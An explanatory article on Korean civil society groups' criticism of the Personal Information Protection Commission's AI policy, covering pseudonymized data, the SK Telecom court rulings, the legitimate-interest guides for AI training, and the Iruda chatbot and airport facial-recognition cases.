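# Korean civil society criticism of the Personal Information Protection Commission's AI policy

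## The commission, its critics and the rules on reusing personal data

The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's privacy regulator, interprets and enforces the Personal Information Protection Act of 2011 (PIPA), the country's general privacy law, which covers both companies and public bodies. Since 2023 the PIPC has also pursued an artificial intelligence policy that has given companies more and more ways to develop AI using people's data without their consent. Several Korean civil society groups oppose much of this policy, arguing that control over personal data belongs to the people it describes and that the PIPC is handing that control to industry. The PIPC responds that data protection and AI development depend on each other.

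### What the commission does

The PIPC sits under the Prime Minister but must by law work independently. The President appoints the nine commissioners who run it. According to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English translation of the *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023), the Prime Minister proposes the chair and vice chair, the chair proposes two more members, the President's party recommends two, and another parliamentary group recommends three. The governing side therefore proposes or recommends six of the nine, though no commissioner may belong to a party and none can be removed without cause.

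The PIPC does the usual work of a data protection authority, such as investigating violations, ordering companies to correct them, imposing fines and mediating disputes. It also makes policy. It works on changes to PIPA, decides how to interpret the existing text, reviews other ministries' bills for privacy risks and draws up a basic plan every three years. The Prime Minister's general power to supervise government agencies covers the PIPC's policy work, but not its investigations, its handling of complaints or its reviews of bills.

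The commission both issues guidance to companies and receives complaints about them, so someone who believes that a company trained a model unlawfully may have to complain to the office whose guidance the company followed.

### The purpose rule

PIPA requires a controller, meaning the company or public body that decides how personal data are used, to state why it is collecting data, collect no more than it needs for that purpose, and use the data for nothing else. If a phone company collects a customer's data for billing and later wants to use them to train an AI model, that is ordinarily a new purpose, and the company needs a new legal basis.

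Article 15 contains seven grounds on which a controller may initially collect data. The best known is consent. A controller may also rely on a contract with the person, a duty under another statute, a public body's official tasks, imminent danger to someone, or an urgent public safety or health need. The remaining ground, "legitimate interests", allows the controller to proceed without consent if its own interest is "manifestly superior to the rights of the data subject" (the person the data describe) and the processing stays within a reasonable scope.

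Article 18, which covers reuse, is narrower. A private company may use data for a new purpose if it obtains separate consent, if another statute specifically allows it, if someone is in imminent danger, or if public safety or health urgently requires it. Public bodies have five further exceptions, such as for criminal investigations. Legitimate interests is not among the exceptions, and none of them applies where the reuse is likely to infringe someone's interests unfairly.

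Article 15 also lets a controller use data without fresh consent for a purpose "reasonably related" to the original one, after weighing the disadvantage to the person and safeguards such as encryption. Two later changes to the rules allow much broader reuse. Since 2020, controllers have been able to use pseudonymized data without consent for purposes such as scientific research. In August 2026, the National Assembly passed an amendment that will let them develop AI with unaltered data if the PIPC approves (권, 2026, *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*).

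### One record in three forms

Most of the dispute is about what a company has done to personal data before reusing it. The following example traces the record of an invented phone subscriber, Kim Ji-woo, through the three forms of data that Korean law distinguishes.

| Form | Name | Number | Age | Location | Position under PIPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Kim Ji-woo | 010-0000-0000 | 34 | Seogyo-dong, Mapo District, Seoul | Personal data; the ordinary rules apply |
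| Pseudonymized | deleted | replaced by the code K7Q2 | 34 | Mapo District | Still personal data, but usable without consent for certain purposes |
| Anonymized | deleted | deleted | 30 to 39 | Seoul, as part of a count of all subscribers in that age band | Outside the law |

Original data are simply data that nobody has pseudonymized or anonymized. Unblurred street video is another example.

To pseudonymize Kim's record, the phone company deletes or replaces enough of it that nobody can tell whose it is without additional information, in this case a separate file that matches K7Q2 to her number. Anyone with both the file and the record can identify her, so the law still treats the record as personal data. The record is also still a row about one woman, and the company can keep adding to it.

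Anonymizing goes further, because the company destroys the code and the matching file, and Kim is counted only as part of a total. The legal test is whether somebody could still identify her, given the time, cost and technology that this would reasonably take. If nobody could, PIPA no longer applies and she has no rights over the figure.

Article 3 ranks the forms by preference. A controller should try to anonymize data if its purpose allows that, and pseudonymize them if not. AI developers often want the reverse order, because the alteration may remove what the model has to learn from, such as a face or a tone of voice. The PIPC has partly adopted this view and speaks of "high-quality unobfuscated data".

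### The critics

The movement behind the criticism began with suspicion of the state. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's interview *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1)*, the activist Chang Yeo-kyung traces it to 1990, when a private in the Defense Security Command revealed floppy disks of files on civilians the military had been watching. The disclosure led to the first Korean lawsuit to assert a right to the privacy of personal information, and in 1998 the Supreme Court recognised that citizens have rights over such data.

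The same year, activists founded the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, which has become the PIPC's most persistent critic. Jinbonet, a member of the international Association for Progressive Communications (APC), ran network services for other civil society groups and campaigned for privacy rights. Chang says such efforts contributed to the recognition of a right to informational self-determination in 2005 and to the passage in 2011 of PIPA, the law that the PIPC enforces.

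By December 2025 Jinbonet was signing statements under a new name, the Digital Justice Network. The name fits a shift in the group's focus toward AI and Big Tech. *폭주하는 AI를 멈춰라* ("Stop the runaway AI"; min, 2026) announced a civil society forum on the group's website. The site's menu lists AI and Big Tech ahead of the older campaigns on resident registration and wiretapping, and the group asks there for donations to help it stand up to Big Tech.

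Chang directs the Institute for Digital Rights (also known in English as the Institute for Information Rights), which does research, policy development and public education. Jinbonet and other groups helped to set it up in 2015 because single-issue campaigning could no longer keep pace with digital policy. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD) is a watchdog with a much broader remit and its own public interest law centre. Minbyun, or Lawyers for a Democratic Society, contributes legal expertise through its Digital Information Committee.

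Open Net Korea has a different background from the other critics, which makes it harder to dismiss them as hostile to business. By its own account, activists, scholars and internet companies had formed an alliance against state regulation of the internet. The alliance won in August 2012, when the Constitutional Court struck down a rule that forced internet users to verify their identities, in a case that PSPD's law centre had organised. Two scholars at Korea University and a major corporate donor then began the talks that led to Open Net's founding in January 2013. It still describes itself as an organisation of lawyers and activists with corporate and individual supporters.

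These groups publish joint statements, file complaints with the PIPC and go to court together. Which groups take part depends on the subject, and a group's signature on one text is not evidence that it agrees with another text. All five signed Open Net's *The National Assembly’s National Policy Committee Must Include Compensation* (2025), a statement on compensation for data breaches, alongside a trade union confederation, a consumer council and a health care alliance. In late March 2026 a broader coalition that includes environmental and women's organisations formed under the short name AI Civil Action. It has focused mainly on the AI Basic Act, a separate law in force since January 2026, rather than on PIPA.

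### "Pro-innovation" in the commission's own words

The label "pro-innovation" is the PIPC's own. It presented its work to foreign regulators as "pro-innovation AI policy implementation cases to reduce legal uncertainty". Its examples included a model for managing privacy risks in AI, guidelines on generative AI, and a trial of software that detects phone scams. For the trial, the PIPC had used a regulatory sandbox, which lifts specific legal rules for a limited time and under conditions.

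The approach dates from August 2023, when the press release *신뢰 기반 인공지능 데이터 규범, 첫 발 떼다* (2023) ("Trust-based data norms for AI take their first step") announced the PIPC's policy direction on the safe use of personal data in the age of AI. The PIPC was responding to a complaint from Korean AI companies, whose sales had roughly doubled in two years to nearly 4 trillion won in 2022, that they could not tell whether their use of data was legal. It decided to regulate AI through principles instead of detailed rules, and to set up a team that would advise developers directly.

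That team would sort requests by type. If a company only needed to know what the law meant, the team would interpret it. If the law had a gap, or prohibited what the company wanted to do, the team would explain how to apply for the regulatory sandbox. If the company could comply by adding safeguards, it could ask for a "prior adequacy review". The company submits a plan that covers the data it wants, how it will process them, the risks it expects and the protections it proposes. The PIPC and the company then work out how to satisfy PIPA, in principle within 60 days. If the PIPC later finds that the company has carried out the agreed measures adequately, it imposes no sanction, as long as circumstances do not change.

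This procedure gives companies considerable certainty. The people whose data they will use have no role in it as the PIPC described it, although the PIPC promised a wider policy council that would include civic groups.

Ko Hak-soo, then the chair, defended the commission's approach to risk, arguing that practical efforts to minimise intrusions on privacy were more important than an unconditional pursuit of "zero risk". The PIPC said it would judge a company's precautions by how hard the company had tried to reduce the dangers, since nobody could remove all of them in advance. It also said that developers could train AI on pseudonymized data without separate consent.

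Three years later these ideas had become the government's medium-term programme. On 3 July 2026 the PIPC presented its basic plan for 2027 to 2029 at a meeting of economic ministers. 방 (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea, in *개보위 "AI 유연 적용 규율로 전환"...'3차 개인정보 기본계획' 발표*, that the PIPC accepted the objection that uniform rules from before the AI era make compliance difficult and restrict the use of data. It plans to move to principles that match the degree of protection to the degree of risk. It will open a support centre for organisations adopting AI, and build regional hubs where they can link pseudonymized and anonymized data.

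The plan also strengthens regulation, so it would be unfair to call it a deregulation programme. The PIPC wants recurring penalty payments to make its investigations effective, new criminal penalties for illegal trade in personal data, and a single procedure that takes victims of a breach from the first report to compensation. It intends to write standards for AI agents that act on their own and for robots that constantly record their surroundings. It also proposes to return to data subjects some of the value that others derive from their data.

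The PIPC argues that all this belongs in one plan because trust and data use support each other. People who expect companies to mishandle their data will resist AI services, and companies with clear rules can build protection in from the start. In September 2025 the PIPC and a council of corporate privacy officers endorsed this idea in a joint declaration that 61 companies signed, according to MLex's *South Korea's PIPC, CPO joint declaration commits to AI growth* (2025). A year later Song Kyung-hee, the current chair, said that innovation cannot last without trust. 뉴스토마토's *제6회 '개인정보 보호의 날'…개보위 "신뢰 기반 AI 혁신 이끈다"* (2026) reported her speech, in which she promised heavier sanctions for serious repeated violations and fines up to 40% lower for companies that invest in protection beforehand.

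The PIPC does impose substantial fines on companies. It fined SK Telecom 134.8 billion won after a leak of more than 23 million users' data. But in a joint statement that Open Net published, critics pointed out that the law already allowed fines of up to 3% of total revenue, that this one came to less than 1%, and that the PIPC had reportedly halved its initial figure. None of the money went to the users. A fine of that size is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry controls the regulator, but the complaint about compensation is valid regardless of the amount.

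Some politicians would like the PIPC to go further towards data use. At a parliamentary audit in October 2026, the Democratic Party lawmaker Park Min-kyu suggested dropping "Protection" from the commission's name (방, 2026, *개인정보보호위원회 이름 변경을?*). Song said she would consider it from various angles.

The critics object to treating personal data chiefly as an input to industry. They argue that companies collect and exploit as much of it as they can, for AI and other uses, while the people it describes lose their say over it and bear the harm when something goes wrong. Chang says AI policy should be "social policy, not just industrial policy", and the groups want a privacy regulator that starts from the rights of the data subject.

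## Pseudonymized data and the meaning of scientific research

In January 2020 the National Assembly amended PIPA and two related laws to make personal data easier to use, and the changes took effect that August. 金 (2022) explains in *韓国における 2020 年データ三法をめぐる評価と課題* ("Korea's three data laws of 2020: assessments and problems") that the package introduced pseudonymization into PIPA and provided for an independent supervisory authority. The PIPC has administered the pseudonymization rules since then.

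### What the 2020 amendment allows

Article 28-2 lets a controller process pseudonymized data without consent for statistics, scientific research, archiving in the public interest, "etc." The public-interest requirement applies only to archiving, not to a company's statistics or research. The company may also pass the data to others for the same purposes if it first removes anything that could identify someone.

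Once the phone company has pseudonymized the record of Kim Ji-woo, the invented subscriber whose number became the code K7Q2, it can study her record alongside those of its other customers. It must store the file matching codes to phone numbers separately, and log what it uses the data for and who receives them. Nobody may process the data to find out who K7Q2 is. If her identity emerges by accident, the company must stop processing the data at once and destroy the identifying information.

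Suppose a card company has a record of Kim's purchases, and the two companies want to study how commuting affects spending. A specialised institution, designated by the PIPC or another government agency, must combine the datasets for them. To take the result away, a company must pseudonymize or anonymize it and get approval from the institution's head. Even with these restrictions, the combined record contains more about Kim than either company had before, and no one needs her consent to create it.

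Article 28-7 then removes most of her rights over the pseudonymized record. She cannot demand to see it, have it corrected, deleted or transferred, or stop its use. The company does not have to tell her where it got the data, how it uses the data, or that the data has passed to a buyer of the business. It does not have to tell her about a leak either, although under the Korea Legislation Research Institute's text of the law it still has a separate duty to report leaks to the authorities.

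Under European law, a company training an AI model first needs a legal basis, such as legitimate interests, and pseudonymization helps it justify relying on that basis. In Korea, pseudonymization itself can allow a company to use data without consent. Kyoungsic Min calls this a "regulatory gateway" in *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use*. It therefore matters a great deal which purposes qualify for use without consent.

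### What counts as scientific research

Article 2 defines scientific research as "research that applies scientific methods". Its examples include basic and applied research, the development and demonstration of technology, and research with private funding. The definition does not require publication, ethical review or any benefit to the public. Commercial work can clearly qualify, since the examples cover companies that pay for applied research or develop technology.

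But the definition is also somewhat circular, because the work still has to be "research". Three invented cases show where this matters.

A hospital that pseudonymizes its patients' records to find out which of them are likely to deteriorate after surgery is doing research under any reading of the definition, even if a drug company pays for it. But the data are unusually sensitive. The law article *가명화 개인건강정보 보호 관련 기본권 보장에 관한 연구* ("A study on fundamental rights and pseudonymized health information") objects that others can use such records commercially without patients' consent or control. Korean guidance on health data does ordinarily require consent for some records, including those on mental illness, HIV and abortion.

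A telecom company might build a model that predicts which customers will switch to a competitor. Designing the model and testing its accuracy look like applied research, although the only likely beneficiary is the company. Using the model to decide whom to call with a discount is marketing. It would also require identifying the customers, and the company may not use the pseudonymized data to do that. So the exemption plausibly covers building the model but not running it on named customers. Companies saw the commercial potential early. In April 2020, before the amendment took effect, *Research on the Use of Pseudonym Data* (Kim Jung-sun, 2020) set out how businesses should prepare to use such data. Kim was a general manager at SK Telecom, which customers sued soon afterward.

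The hardest case is a commercial chatbot whose developer pseudonymizes stored conversations, trains a language model on them and sells access to it. "Technological development" covers at least some of this. However, the developer may keep retraining the model on new conversations for years, with no research question beyond how to improve the product, so it is hard to say when the research ends and ordinary business begins. Conversations are also difficult to pseudonymize because people mention their friends, employers and illnesses in passing. This problem arose with the Iruda chatbot, whose developer used private messages.

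The PIPC favours the broad reading. Its 2023 policy already treated AI training as a permitted use, and its 2026 guidelines, discussed below, expressly cover AI services. The Supreme Court has not had to decide what counts as scientific research, because the case that reached it was about whether customers could refuse pseudonymization.

### The critics' case and the constitutional complaints

The critics argue that pseudonymized data can still be traced to people, that developing a product is not research as most people understand the word, and that people who cannot refuse the use of their data have lost control of it. Several civic groups challenged the amendment in the Constitutional Court, arguing that it violated the right to informational self-determination.

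In 2021 the court's own research institute published a report suggesting that the amendment might be unconstitutional, according to *Implications of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Legislation* (Takagi and Hyun, 2024). The court nevertheless rejected the complaints in October 2023. Kim Hyun-kyung (2024), a legal scholar who supports broad use of pseudonymized data, quotes the court's main reasoning in *「개인정보 보호법」상 "가명처리"와 "개인정보 처리정지권" 해석의 합리화 방안 검토* ("Toward a reasonable interpretation of pseudonymization and the right to suspend processing").

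The critics are right that people can be re-identified from pseudonymized data. The law prohibits identifying K7Q2, which would be unnecessary if it were impossible. The obvious way to do it is with the matching file, but there are others. Thousands of people aged 34 may live in Mapo District. If the row also contains the date Kim signed her contract, her phone model and the neighbourhood where she works, a colleague who knows those facts might be able to pick her out. A careful company would blur or delete such details, but each deletion makes the data less useful, and some developers already complain that pseudonymized data are too poor for their AI.

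The Constitutional Court answered that the harm is limited because pseudonymized data no longer identify anyone by themselves and controllers may use them only for restricted purposes. Critics can accept that pseudonymization lowers the risk and still deny that the reduction is enough to justify removing people's rights. *Legal Issues and the Balancing of Interests in Pseudonymized Information* (2025), a law journal article on the court decisions, argues that the judges gave too little weight to how imperfect pseudonymization is and how broad the permitted purposes are.

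That breadth is the critics' second complaint. The court held that using large amounts of data for statistics, research and archiving helps society accumulate knowledge and develop, and that this important public interest outweighs the private disadvantage. The argument is convincing for the hospital but weaker for the telecom company's customer model, because the company may keep everything it learns to itself. The statutory definition settles whether private research can qualify, but a project that meets it may not produce the public benefit that the court weighed against people's rights.

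PSPD and others argued that without rights of access and suspension, "data subjects have no means to control or monitor" what companies do with their information. The Constitutional Court replied that honouring these rights would defeat the purpose of pseudonymization. To show someone their record, a company would first have to work out which record was theirs. It would need to keep the means of identification readily available and send them along whenever it shared the data, which would make everybody's data easier to re-identify.

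Open Net (2025), in *Open Net condemns Supreme Court's decision on pseudonymization and demands law reform*, accepts that letting people exercise their rights to see or correct pseudonymized data may require re-identification, which is undesirable for privacy and which Korean law prohibits outright. It objects that Korea's Personal Information Protection Act removes these rights in every case, whereas the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, by its account, does so only where exercising them would hamper the research. Open Net has sponsored a bill with the lawmaker Min Byung-duk to change the Korean rule.

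But the court's reply does not hold for a refusal made before pseudonymization. If Kim asks the company to leave her out at that stage, her name is still on the record, so the company can find her row and exclude it without re-identifying anyone. Five SK Telecom customers made this kind of request.

### The SK Telecom case

In October 2020, PSPD, Minbyun, Seoul YMCA and Jinbonet asked SK Telecom whether it had pseudonymized customers' data, sought access to the data, and demanded that the company stop pseudonymizing it. On 19 October, a customer who later sued emailed the company asking it not to pseudonymize their data in future for research, statistics or archiving, whether for its own use or anyone else's. The company refused on 30 October. Kim Dae-hyun reported in *Court Rules "SKT to Stop Pseudonymizing Personal Data," Subscribers Win Lawsuit* that SK Telecom maintained that the law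 restricts rights over already pseudonymized data. Five customers sued on 8 February 2021.

They relied on Article 37, which lets people demand that a controller stop processing their personal data. In a December 2020 handbook, the PIPC itself explained that people could use this right at any time, without giving a reason, even for data processed without their consent. A controller may refuse only on certain grounds, such as when a statute specially provides for the processing.

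The Seoul Central District Court ruled for the customers on 19 January 2023. It distinguished pseudonymizing identifiable data from using the resulting data. Article 28-7 removes the right to object only to the use, so customers could still object to the pseudonymization. The court added that they would otherwise have no way to exercise self-determination over pseudonymized data. It ordered SK Telecom not to pseudonymize the plaintiffs' data.

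The customers won again at the Seoul High Court on 20 December 2023, but the order was narrower. Asia Economy's *Court Orders "SKT Must Stop Using Pseudonymization for Personal Data"* reported that the High Court prohibited pseudonymization only for the purposes in Article 28-2, because the lower court had gone beyond what the plaintiffs requested. The judges noted that pseudonymization under other laws can have a different purpose and scope.

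These rulings worried the industry. An editorial in the same newspaper, *Telecom Companies Facing a Data Lifeline Crisis*, blamed the carriers' defeats on contradictory provisions in one law. Kim Hyun-kyung made the legal case for the companies, arguing that a controller cannot use pseudonymized data without first creating them, so a right to use the data without consent must include a right to create them. Kim compared allowing use but not creation to making people eat only boiled meat while forbidding them to use a pot.

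Commentators pointed out that the law clearly permitted the use of pseudonymized data but did not clearly permit pseudonymizing data, and the PIPC proposed an amendment in January 2021 to address this. The version of Article 28-2 in force after the 2023 revision still mentioned only the processing of pseudonymized data.

On 18 July 2025 the Supreme Court of Korea (2025) unanimously overturned the High Court's judgment and sent the case back. The published judgment leaves out the company's name, but Lee (2025), in *South Korea's top court backs data pseudonymization in national push for AI*, identified it as SK Telecom. The judges held that pseudonymization is not "processing" within the meaning of Article 37, so customers have no right to stop it. They gave several reasons:

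- The law defines "processing" by a list of activities, such as collecting, editing and destroying data. The 2020 amendment defined pseudonymization separately.
- Pseudonymization reduces the risk of identification, while the listed activities can create risks to people's rights. Article 3 places it beside anonymization as a way of protecting data.
- The legislature wanted to encourage the use of data for new industries and technologies, including AI.

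The argument from the wording is the weakest. The list of activities ends with "other similar activities", so the absence of pseudonymization from it proves little. The Korean definition of pseudonymization also describes it as *processing* personal data so that nobody can recognise the person, and uses the same word for processing, *cheori*, as Article 37. Open Net called the ruling illogical, arguing that pseudonymization partially destroys data and that destruction is on the list. The court had already rejected that comparison because destruction leaves nothing to process further. This distinguishes pseudonymization from complete destruction, but it hardly explains why altering a record is not at least similar to editing it.

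The argument about risk is better, but it doesn't address the customers' objection. They objected because, under Korean law, replacing their names with codes also allows SK Telecom to use the data for new purposes without asking them. They had no reason to mind if the company replaced the names for security and otherwise used the data as before. The Supreme Court treated pseudonymization only as protection, even though it also permits new uses of the data.

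The appeal to industrial policy also does not fit well with the Constitutional Court's decision, which justified the same regime on the grounds that it served the growth of knowledge and the development of society. An AI industry may well contribute to both, but critics have long said that the research exemption exists mainly to supply companies with data, and the Supreme Court's account of the exemption's purpose does little to refute them.

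The Supreme Court's reading leaves Korean customers without even a limited right to object. There is a reasonable case for limiting the right, since the data could become misleading if many customers opted out and they differed from those who stayed in. European law does not grant the unconditional right that the SK Telecom customers claimed either. Under the GDPR, someone who objects to the use of her data for research has to give reasons relating to her particular situation, and she has no right to object where the research is necessary for a task in the public interest.

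Kim can still demand that her phone company stop processing her original data, and the company would then have to delete the data, leaving nothing to pseudonymize. But it may refuse if it needs the data to provide her phone service and she has not made clear that she wants to end the contract. Based on the wording of Article 37, her surest way to keep her data out of the company's future research is therefore to give up her phone plan, and even that would not affect data the company had already pseudonymized.

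### The guidelines of March 2026

On 31 March 2026, eight months after the Supreme Court's ruling, the PIPC replaced its guidelines on pseudonymized data. It had surveyed 50 AI companies and all 1,441 public institutions. It concluded that the old procedures were inconsistent and so burdensome that some organisations had given up. Song Kyung-hee, the chair, blamed "complex procedures and conservative operation" for the high barriers to entry (PPC Land, 2026).

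The new guidelines sort projects by who uses the data and where:

| Use of the data | Risk level | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| By the same controller | Low | The responsible employee |
| By a third party, in an environment the original controller still controls | Medium | At least two people, who may confer in writing or online |
| By a third party, outside that environment | High | At least three people, including an outside expert, normally in person |

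The number of standard forms fell from 24 to 10, and low-risk projects need only the essential ones. An organisation may raise or lower the level to suit the circumstances.

It makes sense to require more checks when data leave a company, but the critics are mainly concerned with what a company does with its own customers' data, and such projects now start in the lowest category. If Kim's phone company trains a customer model on its own records, one employee can review the project without anyone from outside, however revealing the records are, unless the company decides to be stricter.

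The changes for AI go further, allowing an organisation to register an "expandable" purpose at the start. In the PIPC's example, a developer building a model to predict cancer from medical images also registers the diagnosis of similar diseases, and reviewers approve both together. Previously, an organisation had to state a specific purpose and a fixed period at the start, and in principle destroy the data once it had achieved the purpose. To use the same data for a related purpose, it had to repeat the whole procedure.

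The developer can also keep the data for as long as it needs them to develop and *operate* the AI service. Extending the period counts as low-risk "repetitive and similar use", so the responsible employee only has to confirm it. The PIPC reasons that the old rules suited one-off research projects, while companies improve AI models continuously.

That accurately describes how companies build AI, but it also supports the critics' point about research. A service that a company keeps improving for as long as it has customers is a business rather than a research project with a question, a method and an end, even if its engineers use scientific methods every day. The statute's reference to "technological development" supports repeated training to some extent. It is much less clear that it supports keeping people's data for the whole life of a product, and guidelines cannot widen the statute. A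 court could still find that a particular service has gone beyond research, but the people whose data it uses are unlikely to know enough about it to sue.

The PIPC also changed how organisations check that pseudonymization has worked. Checking every frame in large collections of images or video was often impractical, so organisations may now check selected parts, draw a statistical sample, or have experts concentrate on the riskiest material. For high-risk projects, the PIPC still prefers a full check where feasible.

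Suppose a company blurs the faces in 3 million video frames, checks 3,000 of them at random and finds no mistakes. Under statisticians' "rule of three", it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1%. Up to about 3,000 of the 3 million frames could therefore still show someone's face. Checking crowded or badly lit scenes separately would help, since mistakes tend to cluster there.

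Open Net had proposed its alternative the previous July, in response to the Supreme Court. It wants the law to remove a right only when exercising it would actually obstruct the research, not whenever the data are pseudonymized. Under that test, the hospital might be able to refuse a patient's request to withdraw halfway through a study, but a phone company would have to explain why its customer model could not work without Kim Ji-woo's data.

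## Legal grounds for training AI on personal data

Pseudonymization helps companies that already hold people's records. A company building a language model also needs huge amounts of ordinary writing, much of it copied from websites whose authors have never dealt with the company. It cannot realistically ask them all for consent. Since July 2024 the PIPC has told such companies that they can rely on legitimate interests instead, provided their interest is "manifestly superior" to the rights of the people described in the data.

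### The legitimate interests test

The PIPC set out this position in a guide on publicly available data, published on 17 July 2024. Earlier that year it had inspected ten operators of large language models and recommended that OpenAI, Google and Meta improve how they handled training data. According to a summary by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the guide covers personal data that anyone can lawfully access, from sources such as blogs, Wikipedia, books, broadcasts and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This includes information published by someone other than the person it describes. The guide excludes private conversations and posts that only some people can see.

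The PIPC issued a second guide, on generative AI, in August 2025. In it, the PIPC confirmed that legitimate interests can justify training on public data and described safeguards in more detail. The guide is not legally binding, but Baker McKenzie's *South Korea Sets AI Standard* advises companies to treat it as the standard the PIPC will apply in investigations.

Suppose Kim Ji-woo, the invented phone subscriber, writes a public blog post about caring for her father after a stroke. She names his hospital and gives her phone number so other carers can call. A company copies the post, along with millions of others, to train a general-purpose language model.

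The company first needs a legitimate purpose. Commercial interests and wider benefits to society both count. Asia Business Daily's *AI Learning via SNS and Blogs, Is It Okay?* reported that the PIPC gives cyberattacks, surveillance and phishing as examples of illegitimate purposes. A general language model easily meets this requirement. But the PIPC also wants developers to define their purpose as specifically as possible, and a company that hopes to sell one model for translation, programming and customer service cannot be very specific.

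The next requirement is necessity. The data must be relevant to the purpose, and the company must not process more than is reasonable. It should choose its selection criteria in advance and exclude data that does not meet them. In the PIPC's example, the developer of a medical diagnosis system should exclude people's income and assets. This requirement works well for a system with one job, but it excludes less as the purpose becomes vaguer. Almost any fluent Korean prose is relevant to a general model, so Kim's post qualifies, although her phone number is not useful for training.

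The company then weighs its interest against Kim's rights, considering the kind of data, how widely she shared them, how it will process them, whether she could have foreseen the use, and how she can exercise her rights. Kim chose to publish the post, which helps the company, but it describes the health of her father, who published nothing. On these facts alone, the company would struggle to show that its interest is manifestly superior.

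However, the PIPC lets a company add safeguards until its interest clearly prevails. Shin & Kim's *PIPC Issues Guidelines on the Processing of Personal Information* (2025) lists the main ones in the second guide. Developers should exclude pages marked against scraping, remove or disguise sensitive data before training, fine-tune the model to make it safer, and filter its inputs and outputs. For Kim's post, the company could delete the phone number and the names, and block answers about her father's illness. It could then plausibly conclude that it may train on the rest.

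The company makes this judgment itself. The PIPC advises it to set up a team under its privacy officer and record its reasoning, but the company does not have to adopt every safeguard and may consider that some make the model perform worse. Shin & Kim warned clients that in most cases it would be unclear whether they met the test. Since the test requires the company's interest to be *manifestly* superior, most companies should arguably fail it if most cases are unclear.

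Data from a company's own users remain subject to the ordinary rules on reuse and pseudonymization. But according to Asia Business Daily's *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal Information for Generative AI Development*, the PIPC said companies may use data collected through consent, contracts or legitimate interests to improve their AI services, a purpose that could cover a great deal of training.

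### The rights to know and to opt out

The digital rights groups do not appear to have published a direct response to either guide. But their general arguments about AI training apply to the guides, as does the PIPC's acknowledgement in August 2023 that developers were increasingly processing data, including public information, in ways that people did not foresee. Someone who writes a public post does not expect a company to train a model on it and sell that model. Under the guide, the writer's expectation is only one factor in the balancing, and the company can use safeguards to compensate for going against it.

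In the interview *'영향받는 자'의 권리* ("The rights of the 'affected person'", January 2026), Chang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights argued that people should have a right to know that a developer is training AI on their data, and a right to demand that it leave their data out. She gave the example of call-centre workers, whose employers do not disclose that AI learns from their calls. Since the law does not yet recognise a right to have data left out, she advised unions to bargain for it.

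The PIPC asks companies to explain their data processing in privacy policies and FAQs, which helps people who already use the service. But Kim would have to guess which companies had copied her blog and then read all their policies, and her father may not know the post exists.

Opting out is harder still, because even if Kim found out and the company deleted its copy of the post, the model may already have learned from it. At a public forum in November 2026, the law professor Kim Do-seung said that personal data can remain in a model after a company deletes them from its database, ZDNet Korea reported. The PIPC expects companies to offer feasible ways for people to exercise their rights and to be open about technical limits, so a company may be able to satisfy the guide by explaining why it cannot fully comply with an opt-out request.

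Opting out before training would be much easier. The closest thing Kim has to a right to do so is the marker against scraping, but on a hosted blog the platform usually controls that marker.

Chang concedes that there is no easy alternative. She would like companies to ask for consent to AI training separately, not in a general consent form, but accepts that the scale of training makes it hard to get everyone's consent in advance. She says a 2024 debate over AI legislation in California produced transparency rules but no right to opt out, because companies fought it so hard. She also doubts that individual consent can do much against companies with so much money and power. She agrees with the PIPC that consent is not enough, but wants to supplement it with other rights, including collective ones, rather than make data easier to use.

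### The Iruda chatbot

The PIPC had to deal with AI training well before it wrote the guides. In December 2020 the start-up Scatter Lab launched Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student, which attracted about 750,000 users in two weeks. Scatter Lab had developed it with conversations from KakaoTalk, Korea's main messaging app, which people had submitted to two of the company's other apps, Text At and Science of Love.

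According to the notes to Chang's interview, Scatter Lab used the messages of about 600,000 people without deleting or encrypting the personal information in them, and trained Iruda on roughly 100 million messages from women in their twenties. Many of these people may never have used either app, since every conversation involves at least one other person. Iruda also made demeaning remarks about gay, disabled and Black people. Scatter Lab suspended it after about 20 days.

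The Institute for Digital Rights complained to the National Human Rights Commission about the chatbot Iruda, but the commission rejected the complaint because Iruda was not human. Chang compares this to reporting a faulty care robot to the consumer agency and being told that the robot is not a person. The institute kept asking the commission to take a position on AI, and in 2022 the commission issued human rights guidelines.

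In April 2021 the PIPC found that Scatter Lab had used the messages beyond the purpose it collected them for. The apps' privacy policies had mentioned "developing new services", but the PIPC held that users could not have expected this to mean Iruda and had not consented to it. Scatter Lab had also collected data on some 200,000 children under 14 without a guardian's consent. The PIPC fined the company a total of 103.3 million won and ordered it to correct the violations.

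When the PIPC asked during the investigation how many of the people were under 14, Scatter Lab replied that it did not know, because it kept no such record. Chang therefore argues that the law should require AI companies to document what they do, since a regulator cannot judge undocumented practices.

The PIPC then published a checklist for AI developers. Asia Business Daily's *Preventing a Second Lee Ruda Incident* reported that the checklist covered how to obtain valid consent, which other grounds a developer could use, and what to watch for when collecting public information. In 2025, four years after the PIPC's decision, a court first awarded damages to the people whose messages Scatter Lab had used.

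### Travellers' faces

In its next major AI case, the PIPC reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a far larger collection of data. From April 2019, the Justice Ministry and the science ministry were developing a system to identify and track travellers in airports. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report by Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights, describes how the Justice Ministry filtered 320 million immigration records and let 12 companies train facial recognition software on about 170 million of them. About 57.6 million of those records concerned Koreans, more than the country's population, so the figures must refer to records rather than people.

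Each record combined a facial photograph with details such as passport number, nationality, birth year and gender. The ministry neither notified the travellers nor asked for their consent. The companies worked in a government laboratory without clear service contracts because the government planned to choose the best performers later.

The government also wanted to help the industry. The agency overseeing the project valued the face data at between 500 billion and 1 trillion won. It explained that companies would otherwise have to get each person's consent and pay 20,000 to 100,000 won per face. It also predicted that the technology would spread to banking and shopping.

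The government halted the project after press reports and a parliamentary audit exposed it in October 2021, and civil society groups petitioned the PIPC. In 2022 the PIPC decided that the Immigration Act permitted the use of the data. It fined the ministry 1 million won for giving late notice that it had outsourced the processing. The ministry had also installed hundreds of cameras in airports to gather footage for detecting "abnormal behaviour". The PIPC said biometric recognition would need its own legal basis, but did not rule on the footage because nobody had used it.

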